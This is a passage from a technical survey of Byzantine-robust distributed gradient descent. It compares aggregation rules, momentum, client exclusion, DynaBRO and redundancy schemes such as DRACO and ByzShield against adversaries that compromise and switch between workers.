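(1 − μ²/(16L²))ᵗ · ‖θ₀ − θ*‖ + √(q/N) + √(d/N)

The first term is what remains of the initial error. The last is the statistical error that any method would have with N data points and no attackers, so the adversary adds only √(q/N). If q is at most of order d, the total error is of the same order as without an attack.

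Suppose 5,000 workers hold 20 data points each, the model has 100 parameters, and the adversary controls 50 workers per round. Then N = 100,000, and ignoring constants the final error is

√(50/100,000) + √(100/100,000) ≈ 0.022 + 0.032 = 0.054

In linear regression with standard Gaussian measurements, μ = L = 1 and the first term shrinks by a sixteenth in each round. If the initial distance is 10, the term falls to 0.054 after 81 rounds. By then, an adversary that moves to 50 new workers every round has controlled 4,050 of the 5,000 workers at some point.

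These figures show how the error scales, but the theorem does not cover an example this small. With c = 1, the condition on N requires about 4.6 × 10¹³ data points, and the example has only 100,000. Because the requirement grows with N, a dataset would need about 10¹⁷ points to satisfy it. The proof also requires C·A to be at most 1/8, while A is about 8.2 in the example.

Most of this gap comes from the logarithms, which may be an artefact of the proof. The factor d² is harder to avoid. In the regression example, one data point can produce a gradient of length d when θ is at distance 1 from θ*. With one data point per worker, that gradient alone adds about d²/N to the variance, which stays bounded only if N is at least on the order of d². A uniform bound must allow for this θ even if the adversary could never reach it. Su and Xu note that N on the order of d would be enough if the changes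 in the gradients had tails as light as a Gaussian's.

The constants are also large. The proof for the filter alone gives a factor of about 228 in front of s√δ, and the paper has no experiments to show how much smaller the error is in practice.

Assuming strong convexity rules out most neural networks. The assumption applies only to the average loss over the whole population, so the loss on the training data may still have many local minima. Adding a penalty on large parameters can make some losses strongly convex, as in ridge regression. Su and Xu add that some non-convex problems behave like convex ones near the best model. In other non-convex problems, the server also has to avoid saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss is not at a minimum.

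### An earlier method with a larger error

In the 2017 method of Chen and colleagues, the server divides the workers into k fixed batches, averages the gradients within each batch and takes the geometric median of the k averages. This is the plain mean when k = 1 and the geometric median of the individual workers' gradients when k = m, the number of workers.

A Byzantine worker can spoil only its own batch, so q Byzantine workers can spoil at most q batches in a round. The proof shows that, with high probability, the number of batches with accurate averages at every θ is at least q more than the geometric median requires. The method therefore still works if the adversary spoils a different set of q batches each round.

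Using batches makes the error larger. Each batch contains N/k data points, so its average has an error of order √(dk/N). The geometric median is guaranteed to be about as accurate as a typical batch, but it doesn't combine the batches to reduce their errors further. Since k must be more than 2q, the final error is of order

√(dq/N)

In the example, that is about 0.22, four times the later method's 0.054. Chen and colleagues suspected that the extra factor of √q, compared with the error without attackers, was not fundamental, and the filter largely removes it.

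The difference comes from the (δ, κ) measure of robustness, which compares a rule's error with the total variance of the honest messages over all d directions. If each direction has variance 1/n, the total is d/n, and a rule with κ = δ guarantees an error of at most √(δd/n), which is again √(dq/N). The filter's guarantee uses the variance in a single direction, so its attack term has no factor of √d.

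The older method does tolerate more Byzantine workers, almost half compared with a quarter for the filter. It also needs less data. N/k must be at least a constant times d·ln(N/k), so the requirement grows roughly in proportion to d instead of d². With 125 batches, each batch in the example has 800 data points, and d·ln(N/k) is about 670. But the constant includes a factor of 121 for that number of batches, so this theorem probably doesn't cover the example either.

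### Why this does not contradict the lower bound

Karimireddy and colleagues' lower bound says that no memoryless method can reduce the excess loss below the order of δσ²/μ, and a moving compromised set extends this limit to every method. Yet the error of Su and Xu's method approaches zero as N grows with m and q fixed. The two results are compatible because the σ² in the bound is the variance of the gradient a worker reports. If σ² instead stands for the variance on a single data point, a gradient averaged over n points has variance σ²/n, and an error of order σ√δ becomes

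σ√(δ/n) = σ√(q/(mn)) = σ√(q/N)

This is the attack term in the theorem. More data per worker reduces it, but adding workers doesn't if the adversary compromises the same share of them:

| Change to the example | Attack term √(q/N) | Sampling term √(d/N) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.054 |
| Ten times the data per worker | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.017 |
| Ten times the workers, with 1% still compromised | 0.022 | 0.010 | 0.032 |

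This is a scaling argument, and it doesn't prove that Su and Xu's attack term is the best possible. The lower bound assumes new noise in every round, which their setting lacks, and it relies on rare but very large honest gradients. With δ = 0.01, the construction needs one gradient in 600 to be about 24 standard deviations from the usual value. With Gaussian noise, the chance of such a gradient would be less than one in 10¹³⁰. Sub-exponential noise can have heavier tails, but extreme gradients are still exponentially rare.

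Without such gradients, a method can achieve a smaller attack term. Yin and colleagues use the trimmed mean to achieve a term of order q/(m√n) when there are few parameters, and show that this is the best possible order. In the example, it would be 0.0022, a tenth of √(q/N).

The advantage disappears when there are many parameters. Zhao and Wan (2023), in *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*, give the trimmed mean's error as d·(q/(m√n) + 1/√N), ignoring logarithmic factors, which is about 0.54 in the example. Su and Xu also multiply this by the radius of the search region, typically about √d, which gives 5.4.

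Su and Xu did not determine the best possible error when q is much larger than d. According to Zhao and Wan, Zhu and colleagues have since used newer mean estimators to get within a logarithmic factor of the best possible error in m, n, q and d. That method also needs an honest majority.

### What if most workers are compromised?

A server cannot overcome a dishonest majority using the workers' messages alone, but it can if it also has some trustworthy data of its own. In a revised version of Zhao and Wan's paper with the same title, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) allow any number of Byzantine workers as long as some workers are honest. The server has n₀ clean data points from the same distribution as the workers' data and computes a gradient on them in every round.

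Earlier methods of this kind used the clean gradient as a yardstick and discarded messages that differed too much from it. Zhao and Wan put their error at about √(d/n₀), which is hardly better than training on the clean data alone. Liu and colleagues use the clean gradient only where the messages are ambiguous:

1. Find the p directions in which the messages vary most.
2. While the variance in the p-th direction is above a threshold, remove messages at random, with a higher chance of removal for those that stand out most in these p directions. Then recompute the directions.
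3. Once the variance is low enough, use the clean gradient in the top p directions and the average of the remaining messages in all the others.

A dishonest majority can split into groups that each look as plausible as the honest workers. If a fifth of the workers are honest, there could be five equally sized groups, including the honest one. The averages of five groups can differ in at most four independent directions, so clean data are needed to resolve only those few directions instead of all d.

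Let h be the share of honest workers. If the adversary can choose whom to compromise after seeing the gradients, the final error is of order

(σ/√h) · (1/√n₀ + 1/√(hn))

apart from logarithms. The number of workers has to grow in proportion to d, but the error itself doesn't depend on d. With 500 workers, 100 data points each, 50 clean data points, h = 0.2 and σ = 1, the formula gives about 0.82. Training on the clean data alone gives about √(100/50) = 1.41 for a model with 100 parameters, and this figure grows with d.

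This protection leads to a much larger error when attackers are rare. In the earlier example, where 1% of 5,000 workers are compromised, the formula would give an error of about 0.37 with 50 clean data points, compared with 0.054 for Su and Xu's method. The error is larger because no term in the formula falls as the number of workers grows.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on linear regression with 400 of 500 workers Byzantine. With 20 parameters it did about as well as earlier methods that use clean data, and with 50 and 100 parameters it did better. It also did better on handwritten digits. However, the Byzantine workers either sent random noise or reversed the sign of their gradients, and the theory allows much more complex attacks. The experiments also used p = 5, while the theorem requires p to be more than 8/h, or 40.

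Researchers disagree about whether a server can obtain suitable data. *Practical Differentially Private and Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning* (2023) argues that a small amount is cheap to obtain, and uses only 20 labelled images for handwritten digits. *A Four-Pronged Defense Against Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2023) calls it unrealistic to rely on a dataset with the same distribution as the clients' data. In federated learning, the server can't easily check whether the distributions match.

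### Does the clean-data result cover a moving set?

Liu and colleagues define one set of Byzantine workers for the whole run and state no result for a set that changes between rounds. Their algorithm doesn't depend on this restriction, since it uses only the current round's messages and the clean gradient. Their single-round analysis also lets the adversary choose which workers to corrupt after seeing the gradients. If the single-round guarantee held in every round, changing the set would cause no extra difficulty.

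The proof does not fully establish this, even when the set of compromised workers is fixed. In the earlier version, Zhao and Wan bound the error at one given model and then add up the chances of failure over T rounds. That is not enough, because the workers and the server reuse their data. A uniform bound like Su and Xu's might close the gap, but the proof doesn't include one.

The method also can't withstand an adversary that knows everything, and Zhao and Wan show why the clean data must stay secret. Suppose the honest gradients are centred on 0 and the clean data happen to average 0.2. An adversary with half of the workers can replace each of their gradients x with 0.4 − x. The server then receives two identical-looking groups of gradients, one centred on 0 and the other on 0.4, with the clean average exactly halfway between them. It therefore learns nothing from the workers' messages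 that it couldn't already learn from the clean data.

Keeping the data secret is harder over many rounds than in one. The server sends out θₜ₊₁ after each update, so an adversary that knows θₜ, the algorithm and all the messages could estimate what the clean gradient contributed and use that estimate to design its next messages. The proof assumes that the p directions in which the server uses the clean gradient are independent of the clean data, and an adversary could break that assumption after the first round.

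## Does it help to remember what each worker sent before?

Su and Xu's server discards every message once it has updated the model. A server that keeps a record of each worker can do better if honest workers draw new random data in every round and the same workers stay Byzantine throughout. If the adversary moves between workers, the record can mislead the server, because it may include messages from when the adversary controlled a worker it has since left.

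### Worker momentum

The simplest record is a running average. Karimireddy and colleagues have each honest worker keep a vector uᵢ, which starts at zero, and update it in every round:

uᵢ ← βuᵢ + (1 − β)gᵢ

In this method, known as worker momentum, the worker reports uᵢ instead of gᵢ, and the server combines these vectors with a robust aggregation rule. The vector uᵢ averages roughly the last 1/(1 − β) gradients, or about 10 for β = 0.9 and 100 for β = 0.99.

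A worker's random errors in different rounds are independent, so averaging reduces them but not a steady bias. If θ changes slowly, the variance of uᵢ settles at σ²(1 − β)/(1 + β). A good aggregation rule lets through a bias of about √δ times the standard deviation of the honest messages, so less noise also means less room for attackers. In the earlier one-parameter example, with σ = 1, δ = 0.1 and μ = 0.1, the effect is large:

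| β | Standard deviation of an honest message | Bias that gets through | Excess loss in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no memory) | 1 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.073 | 0.026 |
| 0.99 | 0.071 | 0.022 | 0.0025 |

The model moves while the average builds up, so uᵢ partly consists of gradients at old values of θ. A longer memory therefore needs smaller steps. Karimireddy and colleagues make both the step size and 1 − β shrink in proportion to 1/√T, and prove that the squared length of the true gradient, averaged over all T rounds, is at most of order

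σ√((1/m + δ)/T)

This bound leaves out a factor that depends on the loss. It falls to zero as T grows, which no memoryless method can guarantee. It also holds for non-convex losses. With 100 workers, 10 of them Byzantine, the bound takes about 11 times as many rounds to reach a given value as it would without attackers.

Each average has to cover only one worker's vectors, because if the server instead averaged its own combined results over time, those results would already contain the bias. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) cites earlier work that likewise found momentum more protective when applied at the workers than at the server.

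To correct for the model's movement, each worker can compute the gradient of the same batch at both the current and the previous θ and use the difference to update its old average. The bound then falls like T^(−2/3) instead of T^(−1/2), though the proof assumes that the gradient on each batch changes at a limited rate as θ changes. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum* (2026) applies momentum twice to reduce the noise further. With 8 Byzantine workers among 20, its methods converged quickly, while an earlier variance-reduction method fluctuated strongly under attack.

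Momentum reduces random noise, but it can't remove lasting differences between workers' data. According to *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025), these differences make the workers' averages drift apart, which can weaken or break robust aggregation.

### Centred clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues also designed an aggregation rule that uses the past. In centred clipping, the server starts from its combined result from the previous round, c, and limits how far each message can pull it:

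c ← c + (1/m) · Σᵢ (uᵢ − c) · min(1, τ/‖uᵢ − c‖)

The server uses a message unchanged if it is within a distance τ of c. It moves any other message toward c until the distance is τ, so q Byzantine workers can contribute at most δτ to the change in c. Suppose c = 1, τ = 0.5 and the messages are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 100. The last message counts as 1.5, and the new value of c is 1.14, while the honest messages average 1.05.

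The rule takes little computation and includes unusual honest messages that a median would ignore. But its proven guarantee is weak. It covers only δ up to 0.1, and at that limit it allows a squared error 400 times the typical squared distance between two honest messages. Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to optimise the constants.

Centred clipping keeps the server's last result but no record of which worker sent what, so without worker momentum it is still subject to the lower bound on permutation-invariant methods. An attacker who knows the step size can also work out the starting point, c, from the server's update, then send a false message just inside the radius τ around c, which won't be clipped. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* presents such an attack, in which the malicious workers use the previous round's momentum as their reference point.

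Centred clipping can also perform badly without attackers. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) combines worker momentum with Muon, a newer optimiser that orthogonalises each update. In the paper's tests with ordinary gradient descent and no attack, centred clipping scored 18.2 and plain averaging scored 40.6. Plain averaging also did better under all three attacks in that comparison, although it has no guarantee against worse attacks.

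### Momentum on CIFAR-10

Karimireddy and colleagues tested momentum by training a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers. They compared momentum coefficients of β = 0, 0.9 and 0.99 under five aggregation rules: the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median, the trimmed mean, Krum and centred clipping. The attackers flipped bits, flipped labels, made small, consistent shifts as in *A Little Is Enough*, or sent a small negative multiple of the honest average as in *Fall of Empires*.

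Without momentum, all five rules lost a lot of accuracy to the small consistent shifts. Momentum generally made training faster and more accurate under every rule, and larger values of β made it more stable. Centred clipping with momentum did best in almost all the tests. Against the two subtler attacks, its accuracy was very close to that of training without attackers.

The number of attackers isn't entirely clear. The main text gives 11 Byzantine workers for the negative-average attack and 5 for the others, while an appendix gives 11 for all of them. The appendix also reports small shifts of 1.06 standard deviations, which is what the attack's formula gives for 11 attackers. For 5, the formula would give about 0.25.

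### Excluding suspects

A server can also use its records to decide whom to ignore. SafeguardSGD, the method of Allen-Zhu and colleagues, does this in every round:

1. Add up the gradients that each remaining worker has sent since the current time window began.
2. Find a worker whose total lies within a distance R of the totals of more than half of all m workers.
3. Exclude every worker whose total is more than 2R from that worker's total, starting from the next round.
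4. Update the model with the plain average of this round's gradients from the workers not excluded earlier.

When each worker's gradients are added up over time, the totals of honest workers drift apart only in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds. If attackers shift their gradients by 0.3 standard deviations every round, their totals are off by 3 standard deviations after 10 rounds, which is about the size of the noise in an honest worker's total. After 1,000 rounds, the shift adds up to 300, while the noise adds up to about 32. SafeguardSGD totals gradients over two windows of different lengths, because escaping a saddle point takes longer than making progress where the gradient is large.

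With suitable thresholds, honest workers are very unlikely to be excluded. A Byzantine worker can also avoid exclusion, but only by keeping its total influence small. The method needs on the order of (δ² + 1/m)/ε⁴ rounds to reduce the true gradient to length ε, while Karimireddy and colleagues' bound for worker momentum is (δ + 1/m)/ε⁴. With 100 workers, 10 of them Byzantine (m = 100, δ = 0.1), the factors in brackets are 0.02 and 0.11 respectively. However, the method with the smaller factor requires the noise in honest workers' gradients to be bounded, or at least to have tails as light as a Gaussian's. Worker momentum requires only that the noise have bounded variance, which is a weaker assumption.

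Allen-Zhu and colleagues tested SafeguardSGD on CIFAR-10 with 4 Byzantine workers among 10. Training on the honest gradients alone reached an accuracy of 91.7%. They compared it with several memoryless rules, including Zeno, which checks each message against a small sample of data. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Attack | SafeguardSGD | Coordinate-wise median | Geometric median | Krum | Zeno |
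|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small consistent shifts | 91.8 | 21.4 | 22.0 | 21.5 | 33.4 |
| Reversed gradients | 92.1 | 22.0 | 59.7 | 57.0 | 22.4 |
| Gradients from 1,000 rounds earlier | 91.4 | 29.4 | 74.4 | 61.8 | 77.3 |
| Reversed gradients, scaled by 0.6 | 89.3 | 21.4 | 23.1 | 12.5 | 74.5 |

Four attackers are more than Krum's original guarantee allows for ten workers, but Krum reached only 22.4% against small shifts from three attackers.

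The attack in the last row was designed to stay just below SafeguardSGD's thresholds, and the server caught none of the attackers. The attack lowered accuracy by about two percentage points on CIFAR-10, and to 60% on the harder CIFAR-100, compared with 68% under the small-shift attack. When the scaling factor was 0.7, the server began to catch some of the attackers, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 returned to 92%.

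Karimireddy and colleagues found a simpler weakness. The server excludes workers one round late, so a worker with a clean record can send one enormous message and ruin the model before being removed. They demonstrated this using random vectors with a standard deviation of 100 million. In principle, the server could easily prevent this by rejecting any message far from the majority before using it. Allen-Zhu and colleagues suggest such a check but leave it out of their algorithm. They also have to run the task in advance on an honest worker to set the thresholds.

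### How a moving adversary turns momentum against the server

Dorfman and colleagues use an example with three workers, only one of them Byzantine at a time, to show how identity switches defeat worker momentum. Suppose β = 29/30, so each worker's momentum average covers roughly the last 30 rounds. The adversary controls each worker in turn for ten rounds, then starts again, aiming to put a false vector v into all three averages.

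When the adversary returns to a worker, about half of the previous bias is still in that worker's average. Each honest gradient has a weight of only 1/30, so after 20 honest rounds, (29/30)²⁰, or 51%, of the bias remains. In its first round back, the adversary adds about 15v to the worker's gradient, which raises the bias to v. In each of the other nine rounds, it adds only v, which keeps the bias there.

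At the end of each ten-round period, the workers' averages contain these multiples of v:

| Worker under control | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

Two of the three workers are honest in every round, yet all three send biased messages. The median contains at least 0.71v, and even a rule that picked the least biased worker would leave about half of v in the result. Since v can have any length, no aggregation rule can limit the bias. Storing the averages on the server would not help, because they would contain the same false gradients.

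The attack needs about 3(1 − β)T switches. A longer memory reduces this number because each false message has an effect for longer. When 1 − β is proportional to 1/√T, as in the convergence theorem, the adversary needs only on the order of √T switches.

Dorfman and colleagues simulated the attack on a quadratic loss with two parameters. They ran 3,000 rounds with 20 random seeds and set the false vector to λ(1, 1), with λ between 0 and 5. For β = 0.9, 0.99 and 0.995, the attack used 999, 90 and 45 switches. Training stalled away from the optimum in all three cases, and the final error grew with λ. A calculation like the one for the one-parameter model gives an excess loss of roughly λ²/4, or about 6 for the strongest attack. When the same worker stayed Byzantine throughout, the final error had no clear relation to λ.

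### Why exclusion loses its value

Excluding a machine removes an attacker only if the attacker can't move to another one. Suppose the adversary controls 10 of 100 workers, and the server permanently excludes them. The adversary then releases those 10 and takes over 10 others. The server has lost the data of 10 workers that are now honest, and it still faces 10 Byzantine ones. If this happens eight times, only 20 workers remain, and half of them are Byzantine.

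SafeguardSGD would have problems even sooner, because it needs agreement among more than half of the original 100 workers. After four exclusions, only 50 of the remaining 60 workers are honest, which is too few to meet this condition on their own.

Allen-Zhu and colleagues therefore offer a version in which the server resets its records and readmits every worker at regular intervals. This also recovers the data of workers that had only a temporary fault. Their proof requires the Byzantine workers to stay the same only between resets, so the adversary can switch workers at each reset. In their experiment the server reset every six passes through the training data, and accuracy stayed high under the small-shift attack.

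Dorfman and colleagues object that an adversary has no reason to wait for the reset. If it spreads its attacks evenly over all the workers within one window, each worker sends false gradients in only a share δ of the rounds. Each attack can then be 1/δ times as strong before any worker's total exceeds the threshold, or ten times as strong for δ = 0.1. The danger may be even greater, because the server compares workers with one another and all their totals would shift by similar amounts.

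Reputation scores have the same weakness. Maric and Abbas recommend tracking how often each worker takes part and capping the weight of those that deviate from the normal pattern. This can expose a group of attackers that appears only in favourable rounds. But an adversary that takes over a worker with a normal record inherits that record.

### DynaBRO: memory within a single round

Dorfman and colleagues compare methods by how many past gradients from each worker can affect one update. The figures for 10,000 rounds ignore constants and, for momentum, logarithmic factors:

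| Method | Length of memory | For T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| ByzantineSGD, a 2018 method for convex losses | T | 10,000 |
| SafeguardSGD | T^(5/8) | 316 |
| Worker momentum | √T | 100 |
| DynaBRO | log T on average | 13 |

The same paper proposes DynaBRO, which is memoryless in the sense used here because it carries no worker's gradients from one round to the next. Instead, workers sometimes compute many gradients at the same θ within a single round. This reduces bias nearly as much as using large batches in every round, but takes much less computation because the large batches are rare.

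Let R(B) be the server's robustly combined result when each worker averages its first B gradients of the round. A round then works as follows:

1. The server draws a random number J, which equals 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, and so on.
2. Each worker computes 2ᴶ gradients at θₜ.
3. The server calculates R(1), R(2ᴶ⁻¹) and R(2ᴶ).
4. It updates the model with the estimate R(1) + 2ᴶ · [R(2ᴶ) − R(2ᴶ⁻¹)].

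If 2ᴶ is larger than T, the server uses R(1) alone. With T = 10,000, the largest batch has 2¹³ = 8,192 gradients, and the server uses a batch that large about once in 8,192 rounds.

The formula is a multi-level Monte Carlo estimator, a technique first developed for stochastic differential equations. The factor 2ᴶ exactly offsets the probability of drawing J, so the expected estimate is

R(1) + [R(2) − R(1)] + [R(4) − R(2)] + … + [R(8,192) − R(4,096)]

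with each R standing for its expected value. Everything cancels except R(8,192). The average update therefore has only as much bias as one from a batch of 8,192 gradients. If the bias with a single gradient is 0.32, it falls to about 0.0035. Each batch size adds one gradient per round to the average cost, so a worker computes about 13 gradients per round, or 130,000 over the whole run.

In exchange, the updates are noisier, because the server multiplies some differences by thousands. Dorfman and colleagues prove that the variance grows only in proportion to log T, and smaller steps can average this noise out.

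The cancellation also requires R(4), for example, to have the same expected value whether the server drew J = 2 or J = 3. The proof assumes this without justification, but Byzantine workers that know J can prevent it by pushing R(2ᴶ) in one direction and R(2ᴶ⁻¹) in the other. The resulting bias would not shrink as T grows. The server could avoid this by requesting gradients one at a time without revealing when it will stop, but that would not work against Su and Xu's adversary, which knows the server's random bits.

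### Switches within a round

The adversary could switch to a new set of workers before every round without harming DynaBRO, because each update uses only new gradients. Switching while workers are still computing is more dangerous. In a round with 8,192 gradients, an adversary that controls a tenth of the workers at a time could compromise all of them in turn and put false gradients in every worker's average. The server would then multiply the resulting error by 8,192.

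DynaBRO has a fail-safe check for this case. If the Byzantine workers stay the same throughout a round, R(2ᴶ) and R(2ᴶ⁻¹) should be close together, and closer for larger batches. The server uses their difference only if

‖R(2ᴶ) − R(2ᴶ⁻¹)‖ ≤ (1 + √2) · CV√γ / √(2ᴶ)

Here V is the largest possible error of an honest gradient, and γ is 2κ + 1/m, where κ measures the robustness of the aggregation rule. C is √(8 ln(16m²T)), or about 13 for 100 workers and 10,000 rounds. If the difference is larger, the server falls back on R(1). A round with a switch can then cause a bias of about the same order as an ordinary memoryless round, apart from logarithmic factors.

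Let S be the number of rounds in which a switch happens during the computation. Dorfman and colleagues prove that the average squared length of the true gradient is at most of order

V√(γ/T) + V²γ · S/T

again leaving out logarithms and a factor that depends on the loss. The first term is the rate for a fixed compromised set. The second is no larger as long as S is at most of order √T, so 10,000 rounds can include about 100 with internal switches at no loss in the rate. Beyond that, the second term grows in proportion to S.

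Whether an adversary stays within this limit depends on when it switches. Suppose it switches after every 100 gradients, regardless of when rounds begin. Most rounds are short and rarely contain a switch, but almost every long round contains one. The switches would affect about 660 of the 10,000 rounds, several times the limit.

### Why this does not contradict the impossibility result

Karimireddy and colleagues showed that no method can converge to the optimum if the adversary can choose different workers in every round. DynaBRO allows this and still converges, because the two results define a round differently. In the impossibility result, a worker sends one message per round, with noise of fixed variance σ². In DynaBRO, a worker can send thousands of gradients before the adversary can next switch workers freely, and the average of those gradients has much less noise.

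If the adversary could switch which workers it compromises after every gradient, every DynaBRO round would contain a switch, so S would equal T and the second term would be a constant V²γ that further training would not reduce. The two results therefore agree, and DynaBRO works only if the compromised workers usually stay the same throughout a large batch.

DynaBRO also depends on a supply of new data, which workers in Su and Xu's setting lack. Dorfman and colleagues assume that all workers draw from the same distribution and that the error of each gradient is bounded.

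A second version of DynaBRO adjusts its own step size and doesn't need to know δ. It combines messages by finding one that lies close to more than half of the others and averaging everything near it. This improves the first term of the bound by replacing δ with δ², but the method tolerates fewer rounds with internal switches. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with 100 workers, δ = 0.1 and T = 10,000, it tolerates about 14 such rounds, compared with roughly 220 for the first version if κ = δ. Dorfman and colleagues leave open whether a method that adapts in this way must be less tolerant of switches.

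### Tests with changing workers

Dorfman and colleagues compared DynaBRO against worker momentum and plain gradient descent on two image datasets, giving each method the same total number of gradient computations and five random seeds. They left out the fail-safe check, which their theory doesn't require here because they define the switches in terms of whole rounds. The experiments therefore don't test the part of DynaBRO that handles switches within a round.

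The first test used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with 17 workers, 8 of them Byzantine. The adversary picked a new random set of 8 every K rounds, for K = 5, 10, 20 or 100, or kept the same set throughout. Byzantine workers reversed their gradients, and the server used the trimmed mean.

DynaBRO's accuracy hardly changed with K, the number of rounds between the adversary's switches. Momentum did no better than random guessing when K was smaller than the length of its memory, about 1/(1 − β) rounds. It failed even at K = 100 with β = 0.99, but with β = 0.9 it still did well at K = 20 and slightly outperformed DynaBRO at K = 100.

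The failure was less severe in a second MNIST test, which used small consistent shifts and the geometric median. Momentum with β = 0.9 performed reasonably well there even at K = 5, although it still did better when switches were rarer.

On the other dataset, CIFAR-10, training used 25 workers and the coordinate-wise median. In each round, every worker had a probability p of becoming Byzantine for the next D rounds, and at most 18 could be Byzantine at once. Byzantine workers sent −0.1 times the honest average.

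| p | D | Average share of Byzantine workers, by calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | About a tenth | Momentum with β = 0.9 slightly ahead of DynaBRO |
| 0.01 | 50 | A third or more | DynaBRO well ahead of momentum and plain gradient descent |
| 0.05 | 10 | A third or more | DynaBRO well ahead of momentum and plain gradient descent |

The last two settings included a noticeable number of rounds in which most workers were Byzantine, and no method here has a guarantee for such rounds. The results were similar when Dorfman and colleagues allowed at most 12 Byzantine workers, so DynaBRO's advantage did not depend on those rounds.

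Momentum's better result in the first setting is plausible, because a median can handle a few averages that contain old false gradients as long as most workers' averages are clean. DynaBRO uses its computation on large batches and makes fewer updates.

Two details of the comparison may favour DynaBRO. Its initial step size was five times that of the other methods in the CIFAR-10 tests and the first MNIST test. Its rounds also used about seven batches on average, so it faced fewer switches for the same amount of computation, because switches came every K rounds. The Byzantine workers were also chosen at random, which is a weaker attack than the planned rotation that defeats momentum.

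### A longer memory for workers that are often absent

*Delayed Momentum Aggregation* uses memory to solve a different problem. If the server contacts only a few workers in each round, most of them may be Byzantine. The method stores the latest momentum vector from every worker and aggregates the stored vectors along with the new ones. As long as Byzantine workers are a minority overall, their vectors are also a minority of those the server combines. When 20% of workers were Byzantine and only 10% took part in each round, the method achieved the best accuracy in tests where existing methods failed.

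Its guarantee assumes a fixed compromised set, and the stored vectors would help an adversary that moves between workers. If the server contacts each worker with probability p, a stored vector is multiplied by 1 − (1 − β)p per round. For β = 0.9 and p = 0.1, a false vector takes about 69 rounds to lose half its weight, compared with about 7 under ordinary worker momentum. An adversary could therefore leave a worker much earlier and still influence the model through the stored vector.

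## Which workers and which rounds would an adversary choose?

Su and Xu's adversary may control any q workers in a round, but it has little reason to prefer some workers over others. The workers all report to one server in every round, their data come from the same distribution, and the server treats a message the same whoever sent it. Any q workers can therefore send q false messages out of m. Konstantinidis, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training*, likewise treat all choices as equivalent when a method simply splits the work equally.

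The choice still matters slightly if the adversary sees the honest gradients first. Suppose 100 workers send numbers drawn from a standard Gaussian, and the adversary wants to lower the median with ten false messages. The median falls to about −0.14 if the adversary takes over ten workers at random, and to about −0.25 if it takes over ten whose honest numbers would have been above the median. Robust aggregation rules allow for this, because their guarantees hold for any set of q workers.

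The choice can matter much more when workers share computations, when they train without a server, or when only some of them take part in each round.

### Giving several workers the same gradient to compute

In a datacentre, the server can hold the data and assign the work, so it can ask several workers to compute the same gradient and compare their answers. Honest answers match exactly, so attackers can no longer disguise a false gradient as normal variation among honest ones.

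*DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) assigns each gradient computation to enough workers that the server can recover the correct gradient in every round. In the simplest version, the server divides the workers into groups of r. Everyone in a group computes the same gradient, and the server accepts the most common answer. If r = 2q + 1, every group has an honest majority no matter which q workers are Byzantine. Training then produces the same model as it would without attackers.

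No method can guarantee this with fewer copies, because with only 2q copies of a gradient, half of them could be false.

DRACO's guarantee holds separately in each round, so the adversary gains nothing by compromising different workers in different rounds. The disadvantage is the extra computation. With 15 workers, tolerating two Byzantine ones requires five workers to compute each gradient, and tolerating seven requires all 15 to compute every gradient.

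In tests of DRACO on a 152-layer network with 45 workers, five of them Byzantine, each worker spent about 21 seconds per round computing gradients, compared with less than 2 seconds without redundancy. DRACO was still faster overall than training with the geometric median, which took the server 161 to 212 seconds per round to calculate. The Byzantine workers were chosen at random in every round, although the theorem covers any choice.

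### How an informed adversary wins the votes

DETOX (Rajput et al., 2019) saves computation by using fewer copies. Byzantine workers will therefore win some of the votes, so DETOX applies a robust aggregation rule to the winning answers. Its guarantee requires that the Byzantine workers be chosen at random and make up less than a fortieth of all workers. *ByzShield* (Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy, 2020) shows what can happen when the adversary knows the groups and picks its workers accordingly.

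Suppose 15 workers form five groups of three, and the adversary controls four workers. Two workers are enough to win a group's vote, so the result depends on where the four are:

- If they are in four different groups, they win no votes.
- If the adversary picks them at random, they win about 15% of the votes on average.
- If they form two pairs in two groups, they win two of the five votes and corrupt 40% of the gradients.

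Without redundancy, four compromised workers would corrupt 27% of the gradients. This kind of redundancy does more harm than good against an adversary that knows the groups.

### Spreading the copies out

The members of each group do exactly the same work, so two Byzantine workers in the same group can corrupt everything it computes. ByzShield ensures that any two workers have at most one gradient in common.

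With 15 workers, the server splits each batch of data into 25 parts and arranges them in a grid of five rows and five columns. Number the rows i and the columns j from 0 to 4. Three formulas then assign the work:

(i + j) mod 5, (2i + j) mod 5, (3i + j) mod 5

Each formula has its own team of five workers, one for each value from 0 to 4. Each worker computes the gradients of the five parts for which the team's formula gives that worker's value. Each part therefore goes to three workers, one from each team. Two workers in the same team never share a part, and two workers from different teams share exactly one, because exactly one part satisfies both their equations.

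The adversary needs two Byzantine workers from different teams to corrupt a part. With two workers it can corrupt only one of the 25 parts, or 4%, compared with 20% for the groups of three. Four workers spread over three teams form at most five pairs from different teams, so they can corrupt at most five parts, or 20%.

This assignment is an example of an expander graph, in which even a small set of workers covers many different parts. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy use this property to limit the damage. Suppose each worker computes ℓ parts, so that q Byzantine workers produce qℓ answers in total. If these answers cover at least β different parts, only qℓ − β of them are second or later copies. The adversary needs (r + 1)/2 copies to win a vote, which is (r − 1)/2 more than the first. The number of corrupted parts, c, therefore satisfies

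c ≤ (qℓ − β)/((r − 1)/2)

With four Byzantine workers in the example, β is about 13.04, so the bound is 20 − 13.04 = 6.96, while the true maximum is five.

### Three kinds of adversary

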